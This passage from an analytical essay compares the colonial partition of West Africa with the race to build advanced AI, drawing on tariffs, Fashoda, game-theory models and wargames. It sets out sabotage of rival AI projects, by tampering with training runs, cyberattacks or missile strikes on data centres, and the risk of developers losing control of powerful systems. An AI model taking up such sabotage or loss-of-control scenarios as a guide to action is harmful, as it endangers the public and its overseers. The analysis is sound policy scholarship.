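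The analogy would fit the AI race much better if one developer's lead turned out to be permanent. Tan expects this of AGI, arguing that a system able to improve itself would pull away from its pursuers and give its owner what writers on AI call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. That lead would exclude others as thoroughly as a border does, and the second mover might get nothing. The leads of 2026 have not shut rivals out, at least between the American companies and the best Chinese ones. But a developer can race for a permanent lead without being sure that one is coming, just as Stairs raced without being sure that Thomson was coming.

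## Fear of being shut out

In West Africa, a power that lost the race for a territory could end up worse off than before, unlike the loser in the worked example so far. British, French and German merchants were already selling cloth, guns and spirits along the coast, and whichever government annexed a stretch of it could tax other countries' goods more heavily than its own or close the rivers to their ships. So a government might claim a place it did not otherwise want, just to keep its merchants' market there.

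### French tariffs in Senegal

Newbury (1968), in *The Protectionist Revival in French Colonial Trade*, used the French archives to trace one such tariff, on a dark blue cotton cloth called guinea. Traders along the Senegal River used guinea to buy gum, gold and salt, and as a kind of money. From 1863 most of Senegal's textiles came from British India by way of Manchester and Bordeaux. The Bordeaux merchants shipped whatever cloth was cheap, regardless of who had made it. The cotton manufacturers of Rouen and of Pondicherry, a French possession in India, were losing the market and wanted protection.

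The governor of Senegal wanted revenue because the French government had withdrawn its subsidy in 1873, which left him to find 400,000 francs elsewhere. In July 1877 a decree imposed an extra 10 per cent duty on foreign guinea cloth. Manchester's Chamber of Commerce protested through the British embassy, and French officials answered that their free-trade treaties with Britain covered no French colony except Algeria.

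The tariff did very little for French cloth. Of the 339,807 pieces that Senegal imported in 1880, only 760 came from French India. Newbury concludes that Bordeaux gained the most, because nearly all the foreign cloth now arrived on French ships from French warehouses. Bordeaux's merchants had opposed the tariff, though. In May 1878, after hearing of a plan for wider import duties in Senegal, they warned that higher costs would leave them unable to compete with British and Portuguese buyers of African produce.

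British traders had other French measures to worry about. France kept foreign ships off the Senegal River and closed the Ogooué, in what is now Gabon. From 1880 foreign ships in Senegal paid one franc a ton to anchor, twice what French ships paid, and from 1883 French goods entering Gabon got a fifth off the duty. Louis Brière de L'Isle, the governor behind the plan for wider duties, argued in 1880 that France had committed too many men and too much money to the market to let foreign industry have it. He was also preparing the advance towards the upper Niger, so British merchants had good reason to expect the same rules further inland.

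### How a free-trading government came to annex

British governments of the 1860s and 1870s saw little reason to own West Africa. British manufacturers could undersell most competitors, so equal access gave them much of what a colony would have, without the expense. In 1865 a parliamentary committee recommended giving up all but one of the West African settlements. But this policy depended on nobody else annexing the places where British merchants traded.

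It began to fail on the lower Niger around 1880. George Goldie had just merged the British firms there into one company, hoping to end competition and pay Africans less for palm oil. A French company then set up beside it, directed by an army officer on loan from the French War Ministry. By 1882 the French had seventeen floating trading stations on the river. In January 1882 Edward Hewett, the British consul, asked London for a protectorate, a colony or a chartered company. Lord Kimberley, the Colonial Secretary, refused. He thought the region unhealthy and its people unmanageable, and he expected wars at the taxpayer's expense.

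In 1883 a French gunboat sailed into Bonny, one of the main palm-oil ports, and its officers tried to get a treaty making Bonny a French protectorate. The chiefs refused. By May both the Foreign Office and the Colonial Office accepted that Britain would have to acquire some political rights on the coast. They argued for months over who would pay before settling on a protectorate, which left African rulers in charge of internal affairs and cost less than a colony. *Europe and Africa* dates the proclamation to 5 June 1885 and gives the protectorate's extent as the coast from the Benin River to the Rio del Rey, near the present border with Cameroon.

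Newbury links this change of mind to tariffs. After talks on equalising British and French duties broke down in 1879, officials in both departments came to feel that protecting British traders meant formally occupying places where Britain had relied on treaties and consuls. The French duties had done British exporters only modest harm, but they showed what a French annexation might bring.

Bismarck gave a similar account of German policy. *Mr. Meade to Dr. Busch* records a conversation in Berlin on 24 December 1884 in which he told Meade, a British official, that German trade did very well in self-governing British colonies but not in the colonies of some other powers. He said he wanted to protect German traders from aggression and did not intend to shield them from competition with special duties. Meade assured him that Britain disliked special duties too. The British government had recently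 found a law in the Gambia that let France, alone among foreign nations, use the river, and had ordered its repeal. Both men defended annexation as a way to keep markets open, though each also had an interest in sounding reasonable.

Even a free-trading government's claim did not always keep a market open. Goldie's firm, which became the Royal Niger Company, received a royal charter in 1886 and used licences and duties to keep out competitors. It ruined competitors including the African traders of Brass, at the mouth of the Niger, who attacked its headquarters in 1895.

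French officials also feared being shut out. Newbury and Kanya-Forstner (1969), in *French Policy and the Origins of the Scramble for West Africa*, cite an 1878 letter in which the director of colonies wrote that British approaches to Segou, a state on the upper Niger, had made France pay closer attention to the region. They also note that France decided to put gunboats on the Niger partly because of rumours that the British were advancing upriver towards Timbuktu.

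### What exclusion adds to the worked example

In the worked example, a claim is worth 100*x* − 150*x*² today, where *x* is the factor by which discounting shrinks a future sum. When the loser gets nothing, the first claim comes in year 8.1.

Now suppose the loser's merchants already trade in the territory, and the winner's tariffs will destroy business worth 20 to them. Being second is then worth −20*x*. Each power will go on undercutting the other until being first is equally bad:

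100*x* − 150*x*² = −20*x*.

This gives *x* = 0.8, or about 4.5 years from now. At that point, occupying the territory costs 120, and the territory is worth 100. The winner loses 20 by taking it and the loser loses 20 by being shut out, which in today's terms is 16 each. Each side makes its claim at a loss because the other would otherwise claim the territory.

If a power would lose 50 or more by being shut out of a port, the port is worth claiming at once, even though the winner pays 150 for something worth 100. If the winner would instead keep the port open, and the loser's merchants would gain 20 from trading there at no cost to the winner, both powers can wait longer.

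| Effect on the loser, from the date of the claim | First claim | Result for each side, in today's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Gains 20 | Year 12.6 | +10.7 |
| Nothing | Year 8.1 | 0 |
| Loses 20 | Year 4.5 | −16 |
| Loses 50 | At once | −50 |

In 1885 the powers promised free trade in the Congo basin. The first row shows why such a promise can slow a race, provided the other side believes it. Each power acts on what it expects to happen if it comes second, so an exaggerated fear of tariffs does as much damage as a justified one. British officials who judged France by the rivers it had closed would have claimed territory sooner than if they had looked only at how much foreign cloth Senegal was still buying.

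### Did this fear drive the partition?

Historians disagree about how far trade explains the partition. In *Africa and the Victorians* (1961), Ronald Robinson and John Gallagher argued that Britain cared mainly about India. On their account, Britain occupied Egypt in 1882 because disorder there threatened the Suez Canal, the short route to India, and the occupation upset France and set off the scramble further south. Cain's *Economic Foundations of British Overseas Expansion 1815–1914* (1980) describes their explanation as an attempt to discredit the idea that economic change in Europe mattered much. A passage reproduced by The Victorian Web names the danger of a general Ottoman collapse as the most important cause.

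If Robinson and Gallagher are right, the competition for West African markets was largely a side effect of a crisis thousands of kilometres away. The partition would still show rivals reacting to each other, but it would be a poor guide to what happens when they fear for their trade. Anyone studying AI races would then have reason to watch for shocks from outside the industry, such as a crisis over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

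Their account has two weak points. Hopkins, in *The Victorians and Africa*, argued in 1986 that later research does not support the claim that Britain reluctantly occupied Egypt to protect the canal. Britain had large and growing economic interests in Egypt, and he traced the causes of the occupation to Britain itself. He also denied that the occupation set off the scramble in West and East Africa.

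The order of events is the other weak point. Newbury and Kanya-Forstner say the decisive change in French policy came in 1879–80, at least two years before British troops landed in Egypt. In 1876 the ministry in Paris had told Senegal's governor that France, still recovering from its defeat by Prussia, could not take on expensive commitments. Three years later Charles de Freycinet, minister of public works and soon prime minister, and Admiral Jean Jauréguiberry, minister of the navy and colonies, were ready to pay for railways and soldiers to reach the interior. French moves along the coast in 1882–83 continued this policy, and Newbury and Kanya-Forstner consider the new French imperialism the main cause of the scramble.

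They do not think that pressure from merchants or changes in France's foreign relations can explain the new policy. Hope seems to have played a large part. Senegal's deputy told a parliamentary committee in 1880 that the trade of the western Sudan, the savannah country inland, was worth 300 million francs a year, about ten times what Senegal's whole trade had fallen to in the early 1870s. On this account, one government started the race because it overestimated the prize, and the others joined out of fear. An analogy with AI would then have to explain separately why the first racer starts, because fear of being shut out explains only why others follow.

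Frankema, Williamson and Woltjer (2018), in *An Economic Rationale for the West African Scramble?*, give trade a larger role. They compiled new price and trade data to measure West Africa's terms of trade, which are export prices divided by import prices. The terms of trade improved by 1.65 per cent a year on average from 1808 to 1884, most strongly in the fifty years after 1835. Hopkins had argued in 1973 that falling prices after the 1860s caused conflicts within Africa, which then drew Europeans in. His evidence came mostly from palm oil, the main British purchase. Frankema and colleagues found that relative prices for gum and groundnuts, which France bought, kept rising until the mid-1880s.

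West Africa also mattered far more to France's trade with its colonies than to Britain's. The table shows West Africa's share of total exports from each country's colonies, excluding British dominions such as Canada and Australia.

| | 1860s | 1870s | 1880s |
|---|---|---|---|
| British colonies | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| French colonies | 13.0% | 9.4% | 15.4% |

Between 1853 and 1885, rising relative prices accounted for 55 per cent of the growth in what French West Africa's exports could buy, compared with 32 per cent for British West Africa. So it makes economic sense that France moved inland first. The three economists add in their summary for the African Economic History Network that trade doesn't fully explain the scramble, since national prestige, tensions in Europe, religious zeal and African politics also contributed.

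Of the three explanations, this one poses the most difficulty for an analogy built on rivalry, because a more valuable prize makes everyone move sooner, with or without competitors. If the territory in the worked example were worth 150 instead of 100, a power with no rivals would occupy it in year 13.9 instead of year 22. An observer who saw several powers moving early might attribute this to rivalry when each was mostly responding to the same prices. Similarly, falling costs and growing demand would speed up even an AI developer with a monopoly.

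Still, higher prices cannot easily explain Britain's behaviour. Kimberley turned Hewett down in 1882, near the top of the boom, but the government changed its mind within about sixteen months, after the French became more active. West Africa supplied about 1 per cent of British colonial exports, too little to make anyone in London eager for it. Fear of exclusion therefore explains how the race spread to Britain, and partly how it spread to Germany, better than how France began it. It explains much less about Egypt or Leopold's personal ambitions in the Congo.

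### The same fear among AI developers

OpenAI began partly out of fear of Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They and several others founded OpenAI that December. The email became public in litigation between Musk and the company.

In September 2017, while OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman. He wrote that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might create one, but they objected that the structure Musk wanted would let him become a dictator too. Musk left OpenAI's board the following year and started a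 competing company, xAI, in 2023.

Both sides in the lawsuit chose which emails to publish, and founders who want money and recruits have reasons to make the stakes sound high. But the emails were private messages among people deciding what to do, so they are better evidence of motive than speeches about beating China. They also show that those who set out to prevent a monopoly can look like the next monopolists to others, as Goldie's company did on the Niger.

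Microsoft's worry was more ordinary. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" when he examined how far ahead Google was in training large models. He thought Microsoft was several years behind. The following month Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI. Its position was close to Britain's in 1883, in that an established business was paying to avoid depending on a rival.

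The fear of an AGI dictatorship goes much further than a fear of losing customers, and rests on the argument, which Tan also makes, that self-improvement would give the first developer of superintelligence a decisive strategic advantage. Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that if each round of improvement makes the next one faster, a lead of a few months can become too large for anyone to close. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this argument to states in *Situational Awareness* (2024), writing that even a modest lead could be decisive in war and might threaten an opponent's nuclear deterrent.

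Two steps in the argument are open to doubt. Progress might slow when research needs more chips or long experiments, which would give those behind time to catch up. A superintelligent system would also have to turn its ability into weapons, factories or control of other people's computers before rivals could react, and a country with nuclear submarines at sea would still have a defence when a competitor first trained a better model.

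A developer or government can take the argument seriously without thinking it probable. In the worked example, a power that weighs losses by their probability treats a one-in-ten chance of losing 500 the same as a certain loss of 50, and claims at once in either case. AI differs most from colonial trade in the alternatives left to the loser. Manchester's manufacturers could sell their cloth elsewhere if they lost Senegal, but someone who expects the winner of an AI race to rule everyone sees no alternative, and may accept a good deal of danger to avoid coming second.

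### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Frontier developers publish safety policies that describe the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will put in place. Several of these policies have made some promises conditional on what competitors do. In its framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall danger, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

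Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. A footnote in Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it recommended for the industry. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

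These clauses rest partly on the argument that restraint is futile once a dangerous system is already available, because a company that holds back then protects few people and loses its influence. That reasoning is fair for a single decision, but if three developers each relax their safeguards to respond to whichever rival has the weakest, all three can end up with weaker safeguards than any of them would have chosen. OpenAI's condition that it stay stricter than the competitor limits how far it would lower its safeguards in response to a careless rival, though each small reduction could still give another developer a reason to make the next one.

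The clauses are good evidence that developers expect competition to put pressure on their safety work, but weaker evidence that fear is the main reason anyone builds AI.

### Profit and curiosity

Developers have other reasons to hurry. Customers pay for better models, and investors expect a return on expensive data centres. Researchers also enjoy the work. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, told the *New Yorker* in 2015 that he could offer the usual arguments for continuing, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

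These motives are hard to separate because they usually lead to the same actions, though OpenAI's early years help a little. OpenAI began as a non-profit with no product to sell, so fear of Google and scientific ambition explain its founding better than profit does. Profit explains more of what it did once it had Microsoft's money and customers to win. Fear is the most respectable motive to admit in public, so there is reason to discount it somewhat when companies use it to argue against regulation.

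Reassuring developers about their rivals could help a lot if fear is their main motive, as it does in the first row of the table above, but it would slow them down only a little if their main motives are profit and curiosity.

### An experiment on falling behind

To study the pressure directly, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them as competing technology companies in a small race (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*). The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

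In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned the player 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, it had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

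Choosing Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only a player who won or tied could suffer this setback. Its probability was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Players could see each other's previous move, position, earnings and accumulated risk.

These rules make a small risk very tempting. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, each earns 59. If one chooses Unsafe once while the other stays safe, the first wins the whole prize, with only a 10 per cent risk of losing it even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent. That player's expected payoff is about 99, while the other earns less than 9.

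Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and they expected people's general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Unsafe play was almost the same at 60 and 90 per cent. This may be partly because, as the sums above show, the cost of a single Unsafe move hardly differs between the two groups. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later.

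The clearest of the other patterns was that people answered an Unsafe move with one of their own. When a player had just chosen Safe and the race was level, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 1.8 or 1.9. People who opened with an Unsafe move also tended to make more of them later, though this link weakened in the fullest analysis.

The experiment gives weaker evidence for the finding in the paper's title, that players panic when they fall behind, than for imitation of a reckless rival. Players who were behind did choose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter. But this effect was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left out the player's opening move. For players who had just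 chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being ahead slightly increased the estimated odds of another Unsafe move.

All these patterns came from exploratory analysis, which is more likely than a registered test to pick up chance results. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that each choice depends on the whole history of the race, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the rival's last move. Everyone played against a rival, and Unsafe paid more in every round anyway, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the recklessness came from competition and how much from the appeal of a higher payoff. Fear and profit are similarly hard to separate in the real industry.

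The risk also fell only on the player who took it, and a careful player who lost the race kept what they had earned. But if a developer loses control of a powerful AI system, its careful competitors and everyone else may suffer as much as it does.

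## Brinkmanship and shared danger

Brinkmanship means pressing a rival by deliberately raising the risk of a disaster that both sides would suffer. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed it in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). If a government threatens a ruinous war over a small dispute, its rival will probably not believe it, because the war would ruin both of them. The government can more believably do something that might lead to war through accident or misjudgement, and let that risk continue until the rival gives in. Schelling compared the two sides to climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. Neither would jump, but one can move down a slippery slope until the other gives in, and then both climb back up.

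### Fashoda, 1898

Fashoda was an abandoned Egyptian fort on the upper Nile, in what is now South Sudan. Many French politicians regretted leaving Egypt to Britain in 1882, and some hoped that a French post upriver would force the British to negotiate or even leave. One scheme, a dam that would cut off Egypt's water, was quite impractical but alarmed British officials. In March 1895 a British minister, Sir Edward Grey, told Parliament that Britain would regard a French expedition to the upper Nile as an unfriendly act.

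France sent one anyway. Captain Jean-Baptiste Marchand set out from the Atlantic coast in 1896 with 132 men, most of them West African soldiers, and a dismantled steamboat. They reached Fashoda on 10 July 1898. Two more French expeditions were supposed to meet them there from the east, but neither arrived. Christian de Bonchamps, a veteran of Stairs's march to Katanga, led one of them.

Meanwhile, General Herbert Kitchener was conquering Sudan for Britain and Egypt. On 2 September he defeated the main Sudanese army at Omdurman, then opened sealed orders to go upriver and find the French. He arrived on 19 September with five gunboats and about 1,500 men. He could easily have taken the fort, but he asked only to raise the Egyptian flag some distance from the French one. Marchand agreed, on condition that this did not settle who owned the place. The two men drank whisky and waited for instructions.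 The British also handed out French newspapers full of the Dreyfus affair, the scandal then dividing France, to show Marchand how little help he could expect.

Lord Salisbury's British government demanded that Marchand leave unconditionally. The Royal Navy drafted war orders and mobilised its reserves, while newspapers in both countries called for firmness. Théophile Delcassé, the French foreign minister, had little leverage. The French navy was much weaker than Britain's, France's ally Russia did not want to fight over the Nile, and Delcassé wanted British friendship in case of a war with Germany. "They have soldiers. We only have arguments," he said. On 3 November the French government ordered Marchand to withdraw.

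Marchand reached Fashoda ten weeks before Kitchener, but this did France no good. A preemptive claim keeps a rival out only if the rival would rather accept it than fight, and Britain, with the stronger navy and more at stake in Egypt, was readier to fight. The danger was probably real, since a few nervous soldiers could have started a battle that neither government had ordered. But it lasted only because both governments kept up their demands, and either could have ended it by sending a telegram to withdraw them. When France gave way, it was publicly humiliated and lost a post in a marsh, but nobody in Paris thought that giving way would endanger the country's independence.

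### Threatening to sabotage a rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect AI powers to restrain one another with threats. They argue that a state about to build superintelligence endangers its rivals because it could either lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished, and a state that foresees this has little reason to try. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and believe that it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

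The sabotage could take several forms, which they arrange as a ladder:

1. Spies learn what the rival is building.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly tamper with training, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles destroy the data centre.
5. The attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

A state could bury its data centre to protect it, but insiders could still sabotage it, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. They want states to tell one another in advance what would provoke each step, to build large data centres far from cities, and to allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a facility that only runs chatbots.

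Secretly spoiling a training run is not brinkmanship, because the damage falls on one side. A missile attack on a nuclear power's data centre is much closer, because nobody could be sure where the fighting would stop. As at Fashoda, the threatened state could end the danger by giving up what its rival objects to.

The scheme has serious weaknesses. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would stop a large project. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks as harmless as training a model, especially while many politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction. They cite a critique by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work".

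Nuclear deterrence also has a clear trigger, because a missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else. An AI project becomes more capable by degrees, and two governments could sincerely disagree about when it has become intolerable. Hendrycks and colleagues list setting such thresholds among the problems that have no neat technical solution. Sabotage may only postpone the danger. France did not send another expedition after Marchand's, but a developer whose training run fails can start again and hide the next one better.

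In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the United States resilient enough to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it. A country that could survive coming second would have less reason to make dangerous threats.

### Striking first

If a threat of sabotage fails, the state that made it has to decide whether to carry it out. Some forecasters expect a losing superpower to do so if states reach no agreement to restrain dangerous AI. They assume that self-improving AI would keep widening the leader's advantage, so a state that is behind gets weaker by waiting. If it can see this clearly, it will eventually expect total defeat unless it attacks. On this view, a leader whose progress is easy to observe is more likely to be attacked than one whose progress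 is hidden.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, explain why such an attack might look reasonable even against a nuclear power. The attacker could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or perhaps small nuclear weapons to destroy data centres and chip factories, and hope that the war stayed limited. They see three ways in which a state could race without running this risk:

- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would do, but then there would be no race to win.
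- It might keep the project secret, which is probably impossible at the necessary scale.
- Its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, but then it could easily lose.

The losing side would strike first only if it believed defeat would be total. James Fearon, a political scientist cited by Rendall and colleagues, thinks countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear weapons even against a superintelligent opponent. If he is right, the losing side would still have a deterrent and much less reason to risk war. The forecast also assumes that AI ability will decide almost everything else. The forecasters accept that events become much harder to predict if progress levels off before AI can automate its own research.

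However, Rendall and colleagues think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. France could do without Fashoda, but a government that expected to lose its independence permanently might not back down so easily.

### What players did in simulation games

Nobody has observed states in the last stages of such a race, but people have simulated them in games. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Tencent, and compete to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

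In "quite a few games", the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from finishing. For example, China and Tencent might jointly hack Alphabet to halt its research or steal it. In about a third of the more recent games, competition for chips led China to invade Taiwan and seize its chip factories, and a few games ended with nuclear weapons. The facilitators came to believe that a runner-up feels justified in attacking if no treaty guarantees its independence after the other side wins.

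Players were also reluctant to delay for safety. Companies often lectured governments on safety while neglecting it in their own research. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most powerful AI a chance to delay. No team delayed because of an imminent safety concern, though many players knew a good deal about the risks. In the few games where the two sides agreed to slow down or build the system together, at least one side usually cheated.

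This evidence is limited to the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and wrote the paper. Most players were American or European, including those who played China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as implicitly zero-sum, with AI progressing faster than they thought likely. Players also don't have to live with the consequences once the game ends, and after spending a day building something, they may just want to see it switched on. The sessions show that intelligent people find a first strike easy to justify in that position, but not how often a real government would order one.

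### Danger without a threat

A developer can make an AI race more dangerous without threatening anyone, by training more capable systems before it knows how to control them. Marchand's withdrawal from Fashoda ended the danger of war over it, but if one AI developer drops out, the others can continue and may still lose control of what they build.

The European winners of the partition kept their gains while Africans suffered most of the harm, whereas the winner of an AI race would share in any catastrophe. This ought to make the racers more careful. During the Second World War, the physicist Arthur Compton considered whether the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, he would accept a risk of at most three in a million. Katzke and Futerman quote his view that it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending the human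 race. But Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of more than one in ten if the only alternative seemed to be falling behind.

### Tan's cancellation argument

Tan argues that a shared danger may not slow the racers at all, however large it is. Suppose that the AI is safe with probability *π*. The first to deploy it pays a cost *I* and, if it is safe, wins a prize *V*. If it is unsafe, each side suffers a loss *D*. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

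- for the leader, *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*;
- for the follower, −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is in both lines, so the difference between them is *πV* − *I*. Leading therefore beats following once *πV* exceeds *I*, whatever the size of *D*. A developer with no rivals would compare deploying with not deploying, and would wait until *πV* also covered the expected loss from catastrophe. Tan calls the range between those two points the suicide region, where each side deploys although it expects to lose by doing so. The region grows with *D*, because a greater danger would make a lone developer wait longer but has no effect on the racers.

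The worked example can include such a danger. The first claim was worth 100*x* − 150*x*² to the winner and nothing to the loser, and came in year 8.1. Now suppose that whoever claims the territory exposes both powers to an expected loss of 40*x*. This could be a one-in-ten chance of a disaster that costs each of them 400. The winner now gets 100*x* − 150*x*² − 40*x*, and the loser gets −40*x*. The two are equal when

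100*x* − 150*x*² = 0,

which is the same condition as before. The rivals still move in year 8.1, but each now loses 26.7. With no rival, a power facing the same danger would wait until year 32.2 and gain 6.

Racers who trust themselves more than their rivals move even sooner. Suppose each believes that the shared loss would be only 20*x* if it led and 40*x* if the other did. Leading and following are then equally good when

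100*x* − 150*x*² − 20*x* = −40*x*.

This gives *x* = 0.8, so they move in year 4.5, and each expects to lose 32. At least one of them must be wrong about being the safer leader. If the true loss is 40*x* whoever leads, the winner ends up 48 worse off.

| Who would suffer the expected loss | First claim | Result for each side, in today's terms |
|---|---|---|
| No danger | Year 8.1 | 0 |
| Both, equally | Year 8.1 | −26.7 |
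| Both, but each thinks its own lead would halve the loss | Year 4.5 | −32 expected |
| Only the one that claims | Year 18.3 | 0 |

Tan calls this extra reason to hurry the "saviour premium", and it grows with the danger. If the shared loss were 100*x* and each side thought its own lead would halve that loss, both would want to claim the territory at once. So the people most afraid of AI can have the strongest reason to build it first, if they also think they would do it more safely. This resembles the founding of OpenAI, whose founders feared what Google might do with AGI. The last row shows that danger does delay the race when it falls only on the side that moves, so Tan suggests making developers liable for unsafe systems.

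Tan also concludes that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race by itself. Everyone would learn that *D* is larger than they thought, but *D* does not affect the decision. The disaster might even speed up the race by making each side more anxious to keep the technology out of careless hands.

The algebra is sound, and it requires only that each side's own loss be the same whoever deploys, not that both sides lose equally. Tan's supporting evidence is weaker. The race between the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of catastrophe, as the model predicts, but it would also have accelerated if the people in charge did not believe the warnings. Tan also compares the payoffs only at the moment of deployment, and leaves for later research how long each side should wait. The most important limitation is that the follower's payoff assumes the rival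 will deploy, so the comparison excludes the option that neither side deploys.

### Models in which restraint lasts

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes in these terms the usual argument for racing, which is that if we do not build AGI, someone worse will. In a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt, each side wants to race only if it expects the other to. Mutual restraint is stable once each side expects the other to hold back.

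Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, begin with the pessimistic version, a prisoner's dilemma. According to Tan's summary, they found that it becomes a coordination game when the harm from misaligned AGI outweighs the advantage of building AGI first. Restraint can then last, because neither side would gain by breaking it. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also found that including the risks that build up during a race in the model could create conditions for cooperation.

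Katzke and Futerman think that the argument for racing to build superintelligence undermines itself. People who want to race usually assume that superintelligence would overpower every existing army. But if it could, losing control of it would be fatal to the country that built it, and rivals would have good reason to attack the project. A rational state should therefore prefer that nobody build it. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

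With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival is doing the same. This is a very low threshold, but it depends heavily on the value of 0 given to being the only one to hold back. If that meant conquest, and the state rated it at −100, the state would need to be about 93 per cent sure that its rival was holding back. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States builds superintelligence because it sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it does and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if it doesn't, and it considers the two outcomes equally bad.

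In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be for a moratorium to serve each state's own interest. Each of two states either races, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses and takes every precaution. A safe win is worth 1, and in a catastrophe both states lose *C*. Racing while the other pauses improves a state's chance of winning. The table applies their formulas to two states, neither of which is ahead.

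| Situation | A joint pause is stable if *C* is above | Pausing is best even against a racing rival if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all; racing alone wins 82% of the time | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all; racing alone wins 68% of the time | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize; racing alone wins 82% of the time | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, either a joint pause or a joint race can last, depending on what each state expects of the other. Above 8.9 times, a state should pause whatever its rival does. If one state is well ahead, it may prefer to pause, while the state behind may keep racing in the hope of overtaking it.

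Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are becoming more worried about losing control, and that a moratorium may therefore be closer than most people assume. They point to surveys, to the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023, and to the safety institutes founded since. Rendall and colleagues, however, find that the Trump administration, while seeking global dominance in AI, has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.

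The model also makes pausing look more attractive than it might be. If both states pause, each still has an even chance of a perfectly safe win, so their "pause" is a slower race without the danger. A moratorium that left both without superintelligence indefinitely would be worth less to a state that badly wanted it. Another limitation, which Roussel and colleagues acknowledge, is that the states choose only once. Real governments could reconsider every few months, and might hold back for years and then sprint near the end.

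### What each side expects of the other

Tan and the more hopeful modellers disagree mainly about what happens when one side holds back. Tan assumes that the rival will go ahead anyway, so holding back gives up the prize without reducing the danger. The others assume that the rival may hold back too, in which case nobody runs the risk. Tan presents this as a difference of timing, with Abraham and colleagues describing a choice states make before a race begins and Tan describing a race already under way.

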